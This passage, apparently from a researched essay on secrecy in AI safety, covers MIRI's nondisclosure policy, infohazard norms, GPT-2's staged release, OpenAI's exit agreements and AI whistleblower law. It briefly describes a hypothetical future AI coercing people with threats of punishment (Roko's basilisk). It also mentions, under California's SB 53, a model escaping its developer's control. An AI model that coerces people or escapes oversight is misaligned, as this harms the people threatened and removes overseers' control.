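| Poor execution | The software and a record of the experiments | Try again with better engineering |
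| A very hard subject | The approaches MIRI tried and how far each got | Try again only with more time or more people |
| A flawed theory | The theory and the point at which it broke down | Give up this approach |

MIRI released none of this with its statement. Outsiders learned that two experienced people had lost hope, that the project had tried to do without gradient descent, and that some staff still believed in the underlying theory. They could reasonably lower their hopes for similar work, but they could not tell how close MIRI had come or whether the staff who still believed in the theory had good reasons. Soares had seen everything and did not know the cause, so publication might not have revealed it, but it would have let other people look for it.

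The forecast of a speed-up is even harder to judge, because MIRI was comparing its progress with the progress it would have made in public, which nobody could observe. A project that failed after three years might have taken longer to fail in public, and finding out early that an approach does not work is a kind of progress. Soares's complaint about slowness does not refute the forecast, because the work might have been even slower in public. The 2020 statement did not revisit the forecast, so Clark's experiment had produced very little of the data he hoped for.

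Soares and Yudkowsky had staked much of MIRI's reputation on this project, but they gave it up and said so publicly when no outsider was in a position to make them. In this respect MIRI did better than critics of secrecy might expect, since Kantrowitz had warned that secret projects protect the errors that powerful insiders do not want to admit. MIRI gave some of the credit to the pandemic, during which many of its researchers had moved to the countryside to live and work in small groups. They found that they tested important ideas faster there and changed course more readily. The insiders seem to have corrected themselves partly by criticising each other more often, which they could do without publishing anything.

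### Paying for work that nobody can read

Donors had to decide whether to support the project long before any of this came out. A reviewer who compared AI safety organisations for donors every year described the problem in December 2018. Donors who fund anyone claiming to do important secret work will sooner or later fund charlatans, but refusing to fund secret work encourages honest researchers to publish dangerous findings to get money. The reviewer accepted that MIRI might be just the kind of group that needed secrecy, but a group might also publish nothing because it has found nothing, enjoys believing that it has exciting secrets, or is doing something wrong.

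The policy deprived donors of evidence about the quality of the research, as a hypothetical example shows. If a donor thinks a group's research is equally likely to be good or bad, and groups with good research publish in 80% of years while groups with bad research publish in 20%, then after a year of silence the donor should think there is an 80% chance that the research is bad. If the group has a rule of publishing almost nothing, silence is about equally likely in both cases and the donor's estimate stays at about 50%. The rule prevents unfair suspicion of good groups, but it also removes evidence that would help donors identify bad ones.

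The reviewer considered several ways for donors to deal with the secrecy. They could rely on researchers whose moral code they understood and trusted, though the reviewer did not think MIRI met that standard and doubted that many other organisations did. They could hope that employees would leak wrongdoing without leaking dangerous ideas. Or large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to small ones. The last option seems the most practical, but it depends on finding donors who can judge the work and are independent enough to say if it is bad. A large donor who has already funded three years of research may be reluctant to admit that the money was wasted.

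A researcher whose work MIRI funded suggested a simpler rule, that donors judge an organisation by its public output and treat the secret part like administrative costs, which they also pay for without reading the results. This works well for small sums. But by the reviewer's figures MIRI spent about $17 million from 2018 to 2020, and the secret work included its largest project, so a donor who followed this rule would have ignored most of what the money was for.

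The reviewer relied little on the other source of information, MIRI's own reports. When MIRI admitted in 2019 that progress had been slower than it hoped, the reviewer gave this little weight, reasoning that such statements mostly reflect how keen an organisation is to sell itself. A reader replied that a disappointing report is less suspicious than a cheerful one, and that without these reports outsiders might wait five years and then discover that the staff had long since stopped believing in the work. In hindsight the 2019 report was a fair warning, and donors who had taken it at face value would have been less surprised the following December.

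MIRI's largest donors kept giving. For 2020 it listed $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other contributors. The total was roughly $6.4 million, about two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. MIRI also announced a new award of $563,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but did not make clear whether the $903,000 included it. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. The list does not show whether any of these donors had seen the unpublished research. They may have trusted the people, liked the earlier public work or read unpublished work they could not discuss. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, and said it would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid.

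### A public result for comparison

MIRI's best-known public result from the years before the policy was logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Mathematicians say that a conjecture is "probably" true, but ordinary probability theory does not explain what they mean, since the statement is either true or false and no experiment is involved. MIRI thought its theory gave at least a clue. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, recalled that the staff had "tried paranoidly" to make sure the result was not dangerous before releasing it, although it contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

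Anyone with the training could read the paper and check the proofs, but opinions about its importance varied. Soares conceded that machine learning researchers were not using it, and that even people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why MIRI was doing the work. But two people who discussed the donors' review recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of MIRI's research until the paper appeared, and then made a substantial grant because its assessors liked the paper. If they remembered correctly, MIRI's public work had earned some of the trust that MIRI later relied on while it worked in secret.

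The comparison is not quite fair, because logical induction was a finished success by the time MIRI published it, and the secret project never reached that stage. Researchers seldom write up their failures even in open fields. MIRI also kept publishing other research, and in 2020 it named two new mathematical frameworks as its most interesting public work. Cartesian frames describes how to divide the world into an agent and its surroundings when the boundary is not obvious. Infra-Bayesianism deals with a reasoner whose list of possible explanations may leave out the true one. MIRI staff also published a comparison of eleven proposals for building safe AI. MIRI warned that this public work was not representative of its research as a whole, so outsiders could not use it to guess how the hidden part was going.

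It is also unclear whether more people would have checked the project if it had been public. A reader of the donors' review argued that almost nobody in universities or industry had examined MIRI's work when its research was public. A few serious outsiders had, and they mostly said they did not see why it would succeed, which is less useful than showing where it goes wrong. This is a good reason not to expect many critics, but one careful critic can be enough. Steiner's doubt about complexity, for example, might have led to a useful check of the theory if he had been able to read it.

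Open projects in the same field also fail, but other people can learn more from them. Ought, a research group in San Francisco, was studying whether many people who each answer a small part of a hard question can together answer the whole. By 2019 it had moved on to the easier task of checking existing answers. The donors' reviewer could see a likely reason, since Ought had explained that a hard question broke up into an extremely large number of parts, and thought Ought deserved credit for finding this out. Another group trying the method would have known to expect this problem, whereas a group trying to replace gradient descent could not learn which problems MIRI had run into.

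### After 2020

MIRI does not seem to have released the project's main technical work since then. In 2021 and 2022 it continued to support the research on a smaller scale while it looked for a better plan. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably come before research, because it no longer expected technical work to succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development. It repeated that the earlier project had largely failed, but did not explain what the project had tried. It has since put much more effort into explaining its general views to the public. MIRI does not seem to have formally withdrawn the 2018 policy, but it is less clear what remains of it.

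Soares's reasoning implies that releasing the old research has become less dangerous. He wrote in 2018 that the worry about speeding up AI mattered less if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, was close and would come from existing methods. Ideas like MIRI's would then have little time to influence how anyone built it. When MIRI polled its researchers in late 2023, their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, and the leading AI companies were still using gradient descent. The work might still contain something that would help those companies, and only someone who has read it can judge that. Writing it up would also take time, which MIRI was already short of in 2018.

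## Infohazard norms among AI safety researchers

MIRI's policy covered its own staff, but many people who discuss AI safety online or at conferences also keep quiet about certain ideas without having signed anything. By custom, a careful person does not spread an idea that might be dangerous. People can apply this custom to far more ideas than an employer's rules would cover, and it is less clear who can overrule them when they are wrong.

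### Roko's basilisk

The best-known case began on LessWrong in July 2010, when a user called Roko posted an argument that a future AI, far more intelligent than people and otherwise benevolent, might punish some of them. Roko suggested that because the AI would want to have been built as early as possible, it might punish anyone who had known about threats to humanity's survival but had not given all their spare income to preventing them. It would particularly target people who had thought about this possibility, because only they could foresee the punishment and respond to it. If the argument was right, reading it put the reader in danger. People later called it Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. Roko meant it as a reason not to build that kind of AI.

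Other users soon rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, punishing people for past actions uses up resources and gains it nothing. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent could carry out the threat anyway, but nobody has proved that someone who followed those theories would give in to it. The two sides would also need to know a great deal about each other. Yudkowsky, the site's founder, later wrote that nobody on Earth knew enough to put themselves in that position.

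At the time, though, Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and the discussion below it, including the objections, and banned the subject for about five years. According to Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, the main source on the affair for several years was RationalWiki, an outside website whose editors thought Roko had been promoting Yudkowsky's work. One editor inferred from the deletion that LessWrong users believed the argument. Slate and other outlets later made similar claims, with no evidence except the moderation. LessWrong users had little chance to correct them, as *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* complained after the ban ended. A critic of the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025 repeated the mistake, presenting the basilisk as a belief that came from Yudkowsky's website, and mentioned the ban.

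Yudkowsky explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's argument was correct. He had worried that somebody might repair it, and since he thought nobody gained anything by reading it, how likely it was to be true didn't matter to him. He described its flaws only in 2014, and reluctantly. He held that experts should never discuss such a hazard, even to explain why it fails, in case a reader finds a way around the objection. If everyone followed that rule, nobody could publicly correct a mistaken belief that something was dangerous.

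The ban failed to stop the idea from spreading, but this may be due more to how Yudkowsky handled it than to suppression in general. He later said that he should have sent Roko a private message asking him to delete the post. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* described a more effective case of censorship, in which moderators of Reddit's technology forum used a bot to remove every post about Tesla and nobody noticed for more than a year. Quiet deletion avoids publicity, but it makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes because they do not know that anything is missing.

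### Conjecture's rules

The basilisk supposedly harmed the people who heard it. AI safety researchers worry more about exfohazards, information that endangers others when it spreads but not the person who knows it. Their usual example is a discovery that would make AI systems more capable. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its internal rules for handling such discoveries. It hoped that readers would hold it to the rules and suggest improvements, and that other groups would adopt similar rules and so could speak to each other more freely.

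Conjecture's rules covered only information that might bring AGI closer, such as code or a theory that helps people train AI systems faster. Conjecture also hid its interest in techniques that others had already published, because news of its interest might draw attention to them. Each project had one of three levels of secrecy.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to make the project more open |
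|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | All project members and a coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Groups named in a document, such as Conjecture's staff | All members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree to make it public |
| Public | Anyone | – |

The coordinator was the company's chief executive, Connor Leahy, who had access to every secret and private project. Any employee could ask him to start a project as a secret, and he had to justify a refusal. Any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable was secret by default.

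At Conjecture, a project member who wanted to let someone new into a secret spoke to the project's leader and then told the other members, who could object. Leahy settled disagreements and could veto a unanimous choice if he had private reasons. Conjecture asked staff to share secrets in conversation and to avoid writing them down. It would dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior managers. Leahy decided whether a leak was deliberate, unless he was the suspect, in which case his deputy decided.

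Conjecture's main reason for limiting what it told its staff was that it expected anything it told all of them to leak. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each, it is 21%, and at 90%, 4%. Conjecture also recognised a drawback of secrecy, writing that people benefit from asking many others about their work.

The same arithmetic applies to releasing results, which Conjecture's rules made much harder than hiding them. If each of a project's five members would independently approve the release of a harmless result 90% of the time, all five would approve it only 59% of the time, before anyone consults the outsiders. Conjecture seems to have accepted this bias towards secrecy deliberately because it thought a leak could be catastrophic.

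The outsiders were the most promising part of the scheme because they did not depend on Conjecture. The candidates included Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and two other well-known alignment researchers, though none had yet confirmed. But the rules required their approval only when the members already wanted to publish, so they could not have challenged a decision to keep something secret. An employee who thought a secret was worthless or already well known would have had to persuade every other member of the project.

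### A critic from inside the field

In 2023 an AI safety researcher who had once supported infohazard norms published a long criticism of them. He still thought people should keep some things secret, such as a completely new technique that made training a hundred times faster. But after seeing the norms in use, he had concluded that people should rarely invoke them.

His main complaint was that nobody can challenge a claim that an idea is hazardous. Colleagues had often told him that they had an idea too dangerous to share. When some of them explained, he found that they had reinvented something published years earlier, with very mixed results. They had not looked for it because a long literature search seemed pointless for an idea they did not intend to pursue. He added that journals rarely publish failures, so an idea that seems new may be one that several graduate students have tried and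 abandoned.

He also thought that the norms rewarded exaggeration. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea appears clever and responsible, and if the idea stays secret, nobody can show that it was bad. He compared this to a market in which traders cannot bet against a stock, so its price goes too high. Inside organisations, access to secrets becomes a mark of rank, and a manager can defend any decision by saying that the reasons are too dangerous to explain. Conjecture had tried to prevent some of this by telling staff that knowing a secret was no sign of status, and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. But staff also knew that their chief executive had access to everything.

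He proposed that people should call an idea hazardous only when they have strong evidence that it meets four conditions:

- It would improve AI systems substantially, by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
- It works on real systems at scale.
- Researchers in machine learning do not already know about it.
- It would only make AI more capable and has no implications for safety.

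These conditions would remove most of the empty claims, but they might also let some dangerous ideas through. To meet the first two, a researcher would have to build and test the idea, and by then more people would know that it works. The last condition would exclude the ideas that worried MIRI most, those that might help with both safety and capability. The critic's evidence also came from personal experience. He could judge only the ideas people were willing to tell him, and colleagues with a real discovery may have been the least likely to talk.

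His argument is strongest on how often such claims are wrong. Anyone who calls an idea an information hazard assumes that it works. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of every 1,000 clever ideas about AI would work, and that a researcher judges any idea correctly 90% of the time. She would think that 108 of them work, but only 9 of those would, so she would be right about one "dangerous" idea in twelve.

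A defender of the norms can reply that a one in twelve chance of disaster is still a good reason to keep quiet. That may justify caution about a doubtful idea, but it gives her no reason to believe the idea or build other plans on it. She could also improve the odds without telling anybody by searching the literature first. Conjecture suggested starting a secret project to find out how dangerous an uncertain line of experiments was, and making it public if it proved safe, which would answer part of the criticism.

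Other writers have suggested ways to support such a claim without revealing the secret. The claimant can demonstrate what the idea does, show it to a third party who will not publish it, or do equally impressive work in public.

### Other replies

The critic had argued that scientific progress comes from large numbers of people, many of them unknown beforehand. Einstein was working in a patent office when he made his early discoveries, and would have had little to work with if a few elite professors had kept physics to themselves. A small circle of trusted insiders would also be too busy to judge every secret.

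A participant in an online discussion disputed this picture. He saw alignment as one difficult engineering project, in which people need only the facts that help them finish it. He argued that small teams have written compilers and game engines, so a small, partly secret group might also solve alignment. But those teams can find their mistakes quickly, because a broken game engine crashes the game, whereas MIRI expected that a failed attempt to align a very powerful system might be catastrophic.

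A researcher who worked on a project with Soares after 2020 gave a more specific defence of privacy. His team was inexperienced and had only a small chance of a big success, and it worried that sharing its ideas had a fixed 15% chance of speeding up dangerous AI. If a success would do as much good as that acceleration would do harm, the work would be worth doing openly only if it had more than a 15% chance of success. He admitted that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance. He also wanted the project to become less private as it went on, because the team then had research directions it needed comments on.

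Information can also be public without being widely known. A summary of writing on information hazards gives the example of poisoning Tylenol capsules, which had long been possible but started happening all at once after publicity. A researcher who finds an idea in an obscure paper therefore cannot be sure that repeating it is harmless.

*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* asks researchers to guard their colleagues' ideas as well as their own. If a colleague tells them something she considers dangerous, they should not repeat it, even if they think it is nonsense and even in a post that refutes it. Researchers disagree about how AI might cause a disaster, and nobody knows whose theory is right. If they all feel free to publish whatever they find unconvincing, either somebody will leak an idea that really is dangerous, or researchers will confide only in people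 who already agree with them.

The norm exempts anything you already knew or later discover yourself. Otherwise a stranger could forbid you to talk about birds by telling you that birds are a hazard. Readers in the comments settled on a more exact version, in which you stay silent until you would have learned the idea anyway.

Keeping quiet seems a fair condition for hearing a secret, and the listener can still object in private. But it stops the people best placed to refute a bad idea from warning others who have heard a rumour of it. After the basilisk ban, outsiders heard a garbled version of the argument and few of the replies.

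### Private reasons for short timelines

The norms have also covered forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which researchers call "timelines". By 2019, some of those who expected AGI soon would not explain why. That year a critic argued that such people were keeping strategy private based on frightening stories with little evidence behind them. She compared them to the American computer scientists who, according to some of their colleagues, had exaggerated the threat from Japan's Fifth Generation computing project to get more government money.

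A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that sharing reasons can be dangerous. If someone expects AGI soon because two existing technologies would work well together, saying so might lead somebody to combine them. He thought physicists had similarly been sensible to avoid openly discussing whether nuclear weapons were possible. He acknowledged that staying quiet could also keep someone from learning that others had already tried the combination and found that it failed. Private conversations would reveal some such facts, though perhaps not all.

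Another participant pointed out that forecasters could publish their probabilities without all their reasons. They could explain the general considerations behind a forecast, such as how long similar technologies had taken, and say how much of it rested on those and how much on private technical arguments. He said that if forecasters disclosed less than this, safety researchers might choose the wrong problems, and many would waste time trying to reconstruct the same arguments. He added that if a private argument is probably wrong, publishing it probably does little harm. The MIRI employee mostly agreed.

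Someone with no connection to MIRI objected that the critic's demand for openness could punish a researcher for being right. If Alice's reasons really are dangerous, she must either spread them or lose her reputation. The critic replied that Alice could instead argue from historical or hypothetical cases, or tell her reasons to Carol, whom she and the doubtful Bob both trust, and Carol could tell Bob how dangerous they are. If Alice refuses to do any of this, the critic said, Bob should trust her less. This reply answers much of the objection, provided that Alice and Bob can find someone they both trust.

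Participants also disagreed about how much harm open discussion could do. One doubted that public debate among a few hundred enthusiasts would noticeably affect when AGI arrived. Another thought it had already had a small effect by encouraging research on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model improves as it gets larger. He thought this research had in turn influenced OpenAI.

Another person recalled a private talk in 2018 hosted by two people close to Open Philanthropy, which provided most of MIRI's funding in 2020. The hosts took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared that others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

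AI has improved quickly since then, so the people who privately expected short timelines may have been closer to the truth than their critics. But outsiders cannot give them much credit, or learn from them, without knowing what they predicted and why, because a forecast can come true for reasons its author did not foresee.

### Biosecurity

People working to prevent engineered pandemics have a better reason for secrecy than most AI researchers, because a description of a dangerous pathogen could help someone make it. In a post, a member of the effective altruism movement described how similar norms worked among the movement's biosecurity specialists. The post quoted several unnamed colleagues, so it gives a few insiders' opinions, and readers can't tell how common those opinions were.

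Senior specialists disagreed about what was too dangerous to discuss, and they could not easily explain their rules without giving examples. Junior people therefore copied the senior specialists' conclusions. One researcher said that newcomers concentrated on a few approved ideas, and that people kept asking him whether he would work on protective equipment or germ-killing ultraviolet light.

The post gave an example of a decision that needs open argument. Buying powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, at $500 each would cost $40 billion, or $8 billion a year, since they last about five years. A government would want to know which pandemics would justify the expense and whether the equipment would work against them, but specialists avoid discussing these details. One of the author's mentors said that advocates who could not give their reasons had made other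 experts suspicious, and that there was already a backlash.

A grant-maker who replied to the post agreed with much of it, but said his organisation also published little because writing takes time and because it worried about public relations and donor relations. He thought it could be more open about all of this without revealing anything dangerous. Some of the field's silence therefore had little to do with hazards, although outsiders could easily assume that it did.

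### GPT-2

Critics usually cannot test a claim that releasing something would be hazardous, but they could test the one OpenAI made about GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a program that had learned to write by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news and spam. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

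VentureBeat reported that other researchers could not fully verify the results. The EFF, a digital rights group, criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up, and MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could make lasting progress only if researchers considered how people might misuse their models.

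OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and asked outside researchers to study them. The table lists each version's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and how credible people found its writing in a survey by Cornell University researchers.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
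| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step added little, and OpenAI gave this as one reason for releasing the full model. It had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had not found anyone doing so. The lack of known misuse was fairly good evidence that the company had overestimated the immediate danger, but weaker evidence about the full model, because people could use only the smaller ones for most of the nine months.

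The delay did not keep the technology scarce for long either. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two Brown University master's students with no experience of language models then built and released their own version, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that so many people could do the same that secrecy was pointless, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. One willing group was enough to undo the restriction, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

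Another student, Connor Leahy, who would later run Conjecture, had come close to doing this earlier. In June 2019 he announced that he had replicated the full model and would release it on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to. People at OpenAI talked to him for an hour without changing his mind. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then convinced him that researchers needed a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before anyone built something truly dangerous.

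Leahy had also overestimated his copy of GPT-2. With OpenAI's help, he discovered that it was much worse than the original. On one standard test of predicting text, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model scored 109.47. He explained in *Addendum* that he had mixed his training data with his test data and used measures he did not understand. He thought his model was probably less dangerous than the small one OpenAI had already released.

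Leahy corrected the mistake within six days because he had announced his plan and discussed it with people who knew more than he did. If he had quietly decided that the model was too dangerous to mention, he might have gone on believing in it. Some readers were less impressed that he changed his mind, since he lost little by giving up a weak model and important people had treated him with respect. Leahy called the decision mostly symbolic.

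### Signs of change

It is hard to judge whether the norms have loosened since then, because people who keep quiet leave little evidence. Forecasts do seem easier to discuss now. In early 2024 MIRI published its researchers' estimates of when AGI would arrive, a subject that the hosts of the 2018 talk had wanted to keep confidential. But the 2019 dispute was mainly about the reasons behind such estimates, which are harder to publish than the estimates themselves.

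A worry like the one behind the basilisk ban still makes some people hesitate to discuss whether a future AI might threaten to cause vast suffering, in case the discussion gives it the idea. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that any system able to carry out such a threat would already have thought of it, since people have threatened each other with eternal torment for thousands of years.

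## Confidentiality agreements and employees who speak out

Custom alone keeps many AI safety researchers quiet, but people who work for governments and companies have usually signed confidentiality agreements as well. An employee who thinks the secret reasoning is wrong may be the only person who can tell outside critics. Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the Pentagon Papers to the press in 1971, spent much of his later life asking why so few insiders speak out.

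### Why officials stay silent

Officials keep secrets partly because of what they could lose by telling them. Ellsberg's 2010 essay *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing* lists these losses, including clearances, careers and retirement benefits. Prison used to be a smaller danger than officials believed. Ellsberg's own prosecution was the first ever for a leak, and only two presidents between Nixon and Obama brought another, one case each. The Obama administration had brought seven by the end of 2012.

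Ellsberg thought these penalties explained most of the silence, but probably not all of it. Officials promise to keep secrets before they know what the secrets are, and over the years they come to take pride in being trusted. Anyone who breaks the promise also loses his friends, because they have clearances of their own to protect. For at least fifteen years after Ellsberg's trial ended in 1973, all but two or three of his former colleagues at RAND and in the government avoided being in the same room as him.

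Secrecy can also require lying to people who have clearances. Ellsberg's friend Tony Russo, who worked at RAND and had a top-secret clearance, asked him several times whether he knew anyone with access to a certain study of the Vietnam War. Ellsberg said no, although he had helped write it and kept a copy in his office safe.

Outsiders therefore can't infer much from silence about what insiders think. In *The Man Who Leaked the Pentagon Papers Is Scared*, an interview by Kingsbury (2023), Ellsberg said that many of his government colleagues had also opposed the war. He also said that Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about American surveillance, had told him that everybody Snowden dealt with thought the surveillance was wrong. Leakers may exaggerate how many people agreed with them, but some probably did.

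Ellsberg thought an insider's word was seldom enough, since officials would deny it and most of the public would believe the officials. He needed documents, and he argued that releasing them had done no harm, because the government never showed that any line of the Pentagon Papers had damaged national security. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because no jury decided the question after the judge dismissed the charges for government misconduct, and the newest material was already three years old.

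### The nuclear papers

Ellsberg said he had also copied a second set of secrets, on American plans for nuclear war, some of which he had drafted. According to Undark, he made a "tactical judgment" to release the Vietnam papers first. While he awaited trial, his brother Harry hid the nuclear papers in a compost heap and then moved them to a local dump to keep them from the FBI. A tropical storm wrecked the dump, and the papers were never found.

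In *Omnicide*, an excerpt from his later book *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg writes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected their plans in the early 1960s to kill six hundred million people. He thinks the plans would have killed nearly everyone then alive, about three billion people, because smoke from burning cities would have blocked sunlight and destroyed harvests around the world. Scientists first described this effect, called nuclear winter, in print in 1983.

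The Joint Chiefs did not know about nuclear winter, so their documents would not have revealed it. But if Ellsberg had published the plans in the early 1970s, scientists would have had a reason to ask what would happen if so many cities burned at once. His account came out decades later, and readers had to rely on his memory and whatever the government had declassified. Foresight Institute's *Nuclear Risks*, notes on one of his talks, records that three-quarters of what survived became public in 2008.

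The government had a much better case for keeping these papers secret than it had for the Vietnam history. Current targets and timetables could have helped Soviet planners, but the expected number of deaths would have helped them very little and was probably what the public most needed to know.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been making departing employees choose between their shares and their right to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her account of the agreement, which forbade them ever to criticise OpenAI or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and risked nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali,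 Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause that allowed this. Gizmodo reported that leaked documents with his signature suggested otherwise. On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity if they spoke out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company removed the clause from its exit papers and released former staff from the ban on criticism, except where the ban was mutual. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised.

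The secrecy of the agreement made it hard to tell how many people it had silenced. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post that quotes the clauses, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed it. At first only five had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. The post invited former employees who were free to speak to say so, which would make the others' silence more noticeable. Several people replied that they had never signed, including some who now worked on AI policy or safety testing. One who had signed explained why others might still be quiet. OpenAI had released him from the ban on criticism but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret, so he had asked the company for permission before mentioning it.

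Another former employee, who had moved to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, thought that the ban on criticism mattered less than ordinary confidentiality. Nondisclosure agreements already prohibited criticism based on what someone had seen inside a company, so the extra ban affected only criticism based on public information. Critics also faced pressures unrelated to contracts, because a company might become less willing to collaborate or make life harder for their friends who still worked there.

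If this is right, OpenAI gave up the less important restriction. A former employee could now say the company was careless, but usually could not publish the evidence.

### A right to warn

Less than two weeks later, on 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the dangers of their systems that they had little obligation to share. Whistleblower laws did not help much, because they mostly protected people who reported illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

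- Companies should not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
- Employees should have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Employees should be free to raise concerns in public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

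The signatories accepted that once a proper anonymous process existed, people should try it before going public. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go straight to the public.

The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which supports the letter's point about fear of retaliation. But the signatories described no particular incident, so readers could not check whether any company had mishandled a risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also pointed to this lack of detail. It noted that most of OpenAI's staff, whose equity stood to be worth millions, had threatened to quit in 2023 unless Altman returned as chief executive. A critic inside the company therefore faced opposition from colleagues as well as managers, much as Ellsberg had.

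OpenAI had already met part of the first request in May. A week before the letter, it also set up a Safety and Security Committee, which according to VentureBeat included many of its board members. Such a committee could hear complaints, but the signatories had also asked for a way to reach people outside the company.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish information about how they manage catastrophic risks. It also protects some employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken. The table compares SB 53 with the other main rules.

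| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's new protections | Employees responsible for handling the risk of serious safety incidents | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A breach of any law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, certain people in the company |
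| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through their work | A breach of the AI Act, since August 2026 | The employer, public authorities and, on conditions, the public |
| Proposed US federal law | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, failure to deal with a specific danger | The federal government |

The bill the California Legislature passed defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The AI model would also have to contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

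The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear which employees the new protections cover, and that they exclude contractors, whom companies often hire to test their models. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove that it would have punished them anyway. The employee can sue for damages, but California can fine the company at most $10,000 for retaliation.

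The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be the most useful part of the law for checking companies' reasoning. An employee who knows that a published claim is false can report it to the state. But the ban doesn't apply to reasonable statements that a company made in good faith. Many errors in secret Cold War analysis were honest, including the forecasts of hundreds of Soviet missiles. An employee who found an honest mistake in a company's safety argument would probably be protected only if the mistake hid a danger that met the law's definition of catastrophic, or if the company had broken some other rule.

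Reporting an error to the attorney general does not make it public. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law because the legislature thought they might contain information that could endanger the public. From 2027, the attorney general will publish a yearly summary without names. The law does not explicitly protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, even if the danger is immediate. An employee could therefore correct a company's claim without any outside expert learning what was wrong with it. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law.

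European law gives employees more room to go public. Under the EU directive, they can do so if they have already reported the problem and nobody has taken appropriate action. They can also do so if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger to the public, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or achieve little. The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

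People who would rather report privately can use an anonymous online tool run by the European Commission's AI Office. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the office should tell them within fourteen working days whether it can handle the case, and normally give them feedback within three months.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026),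 Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI safety laws, but the White House remains Republican and the firm calls the laws' scope and timing uncertain.

### Departures in 2026

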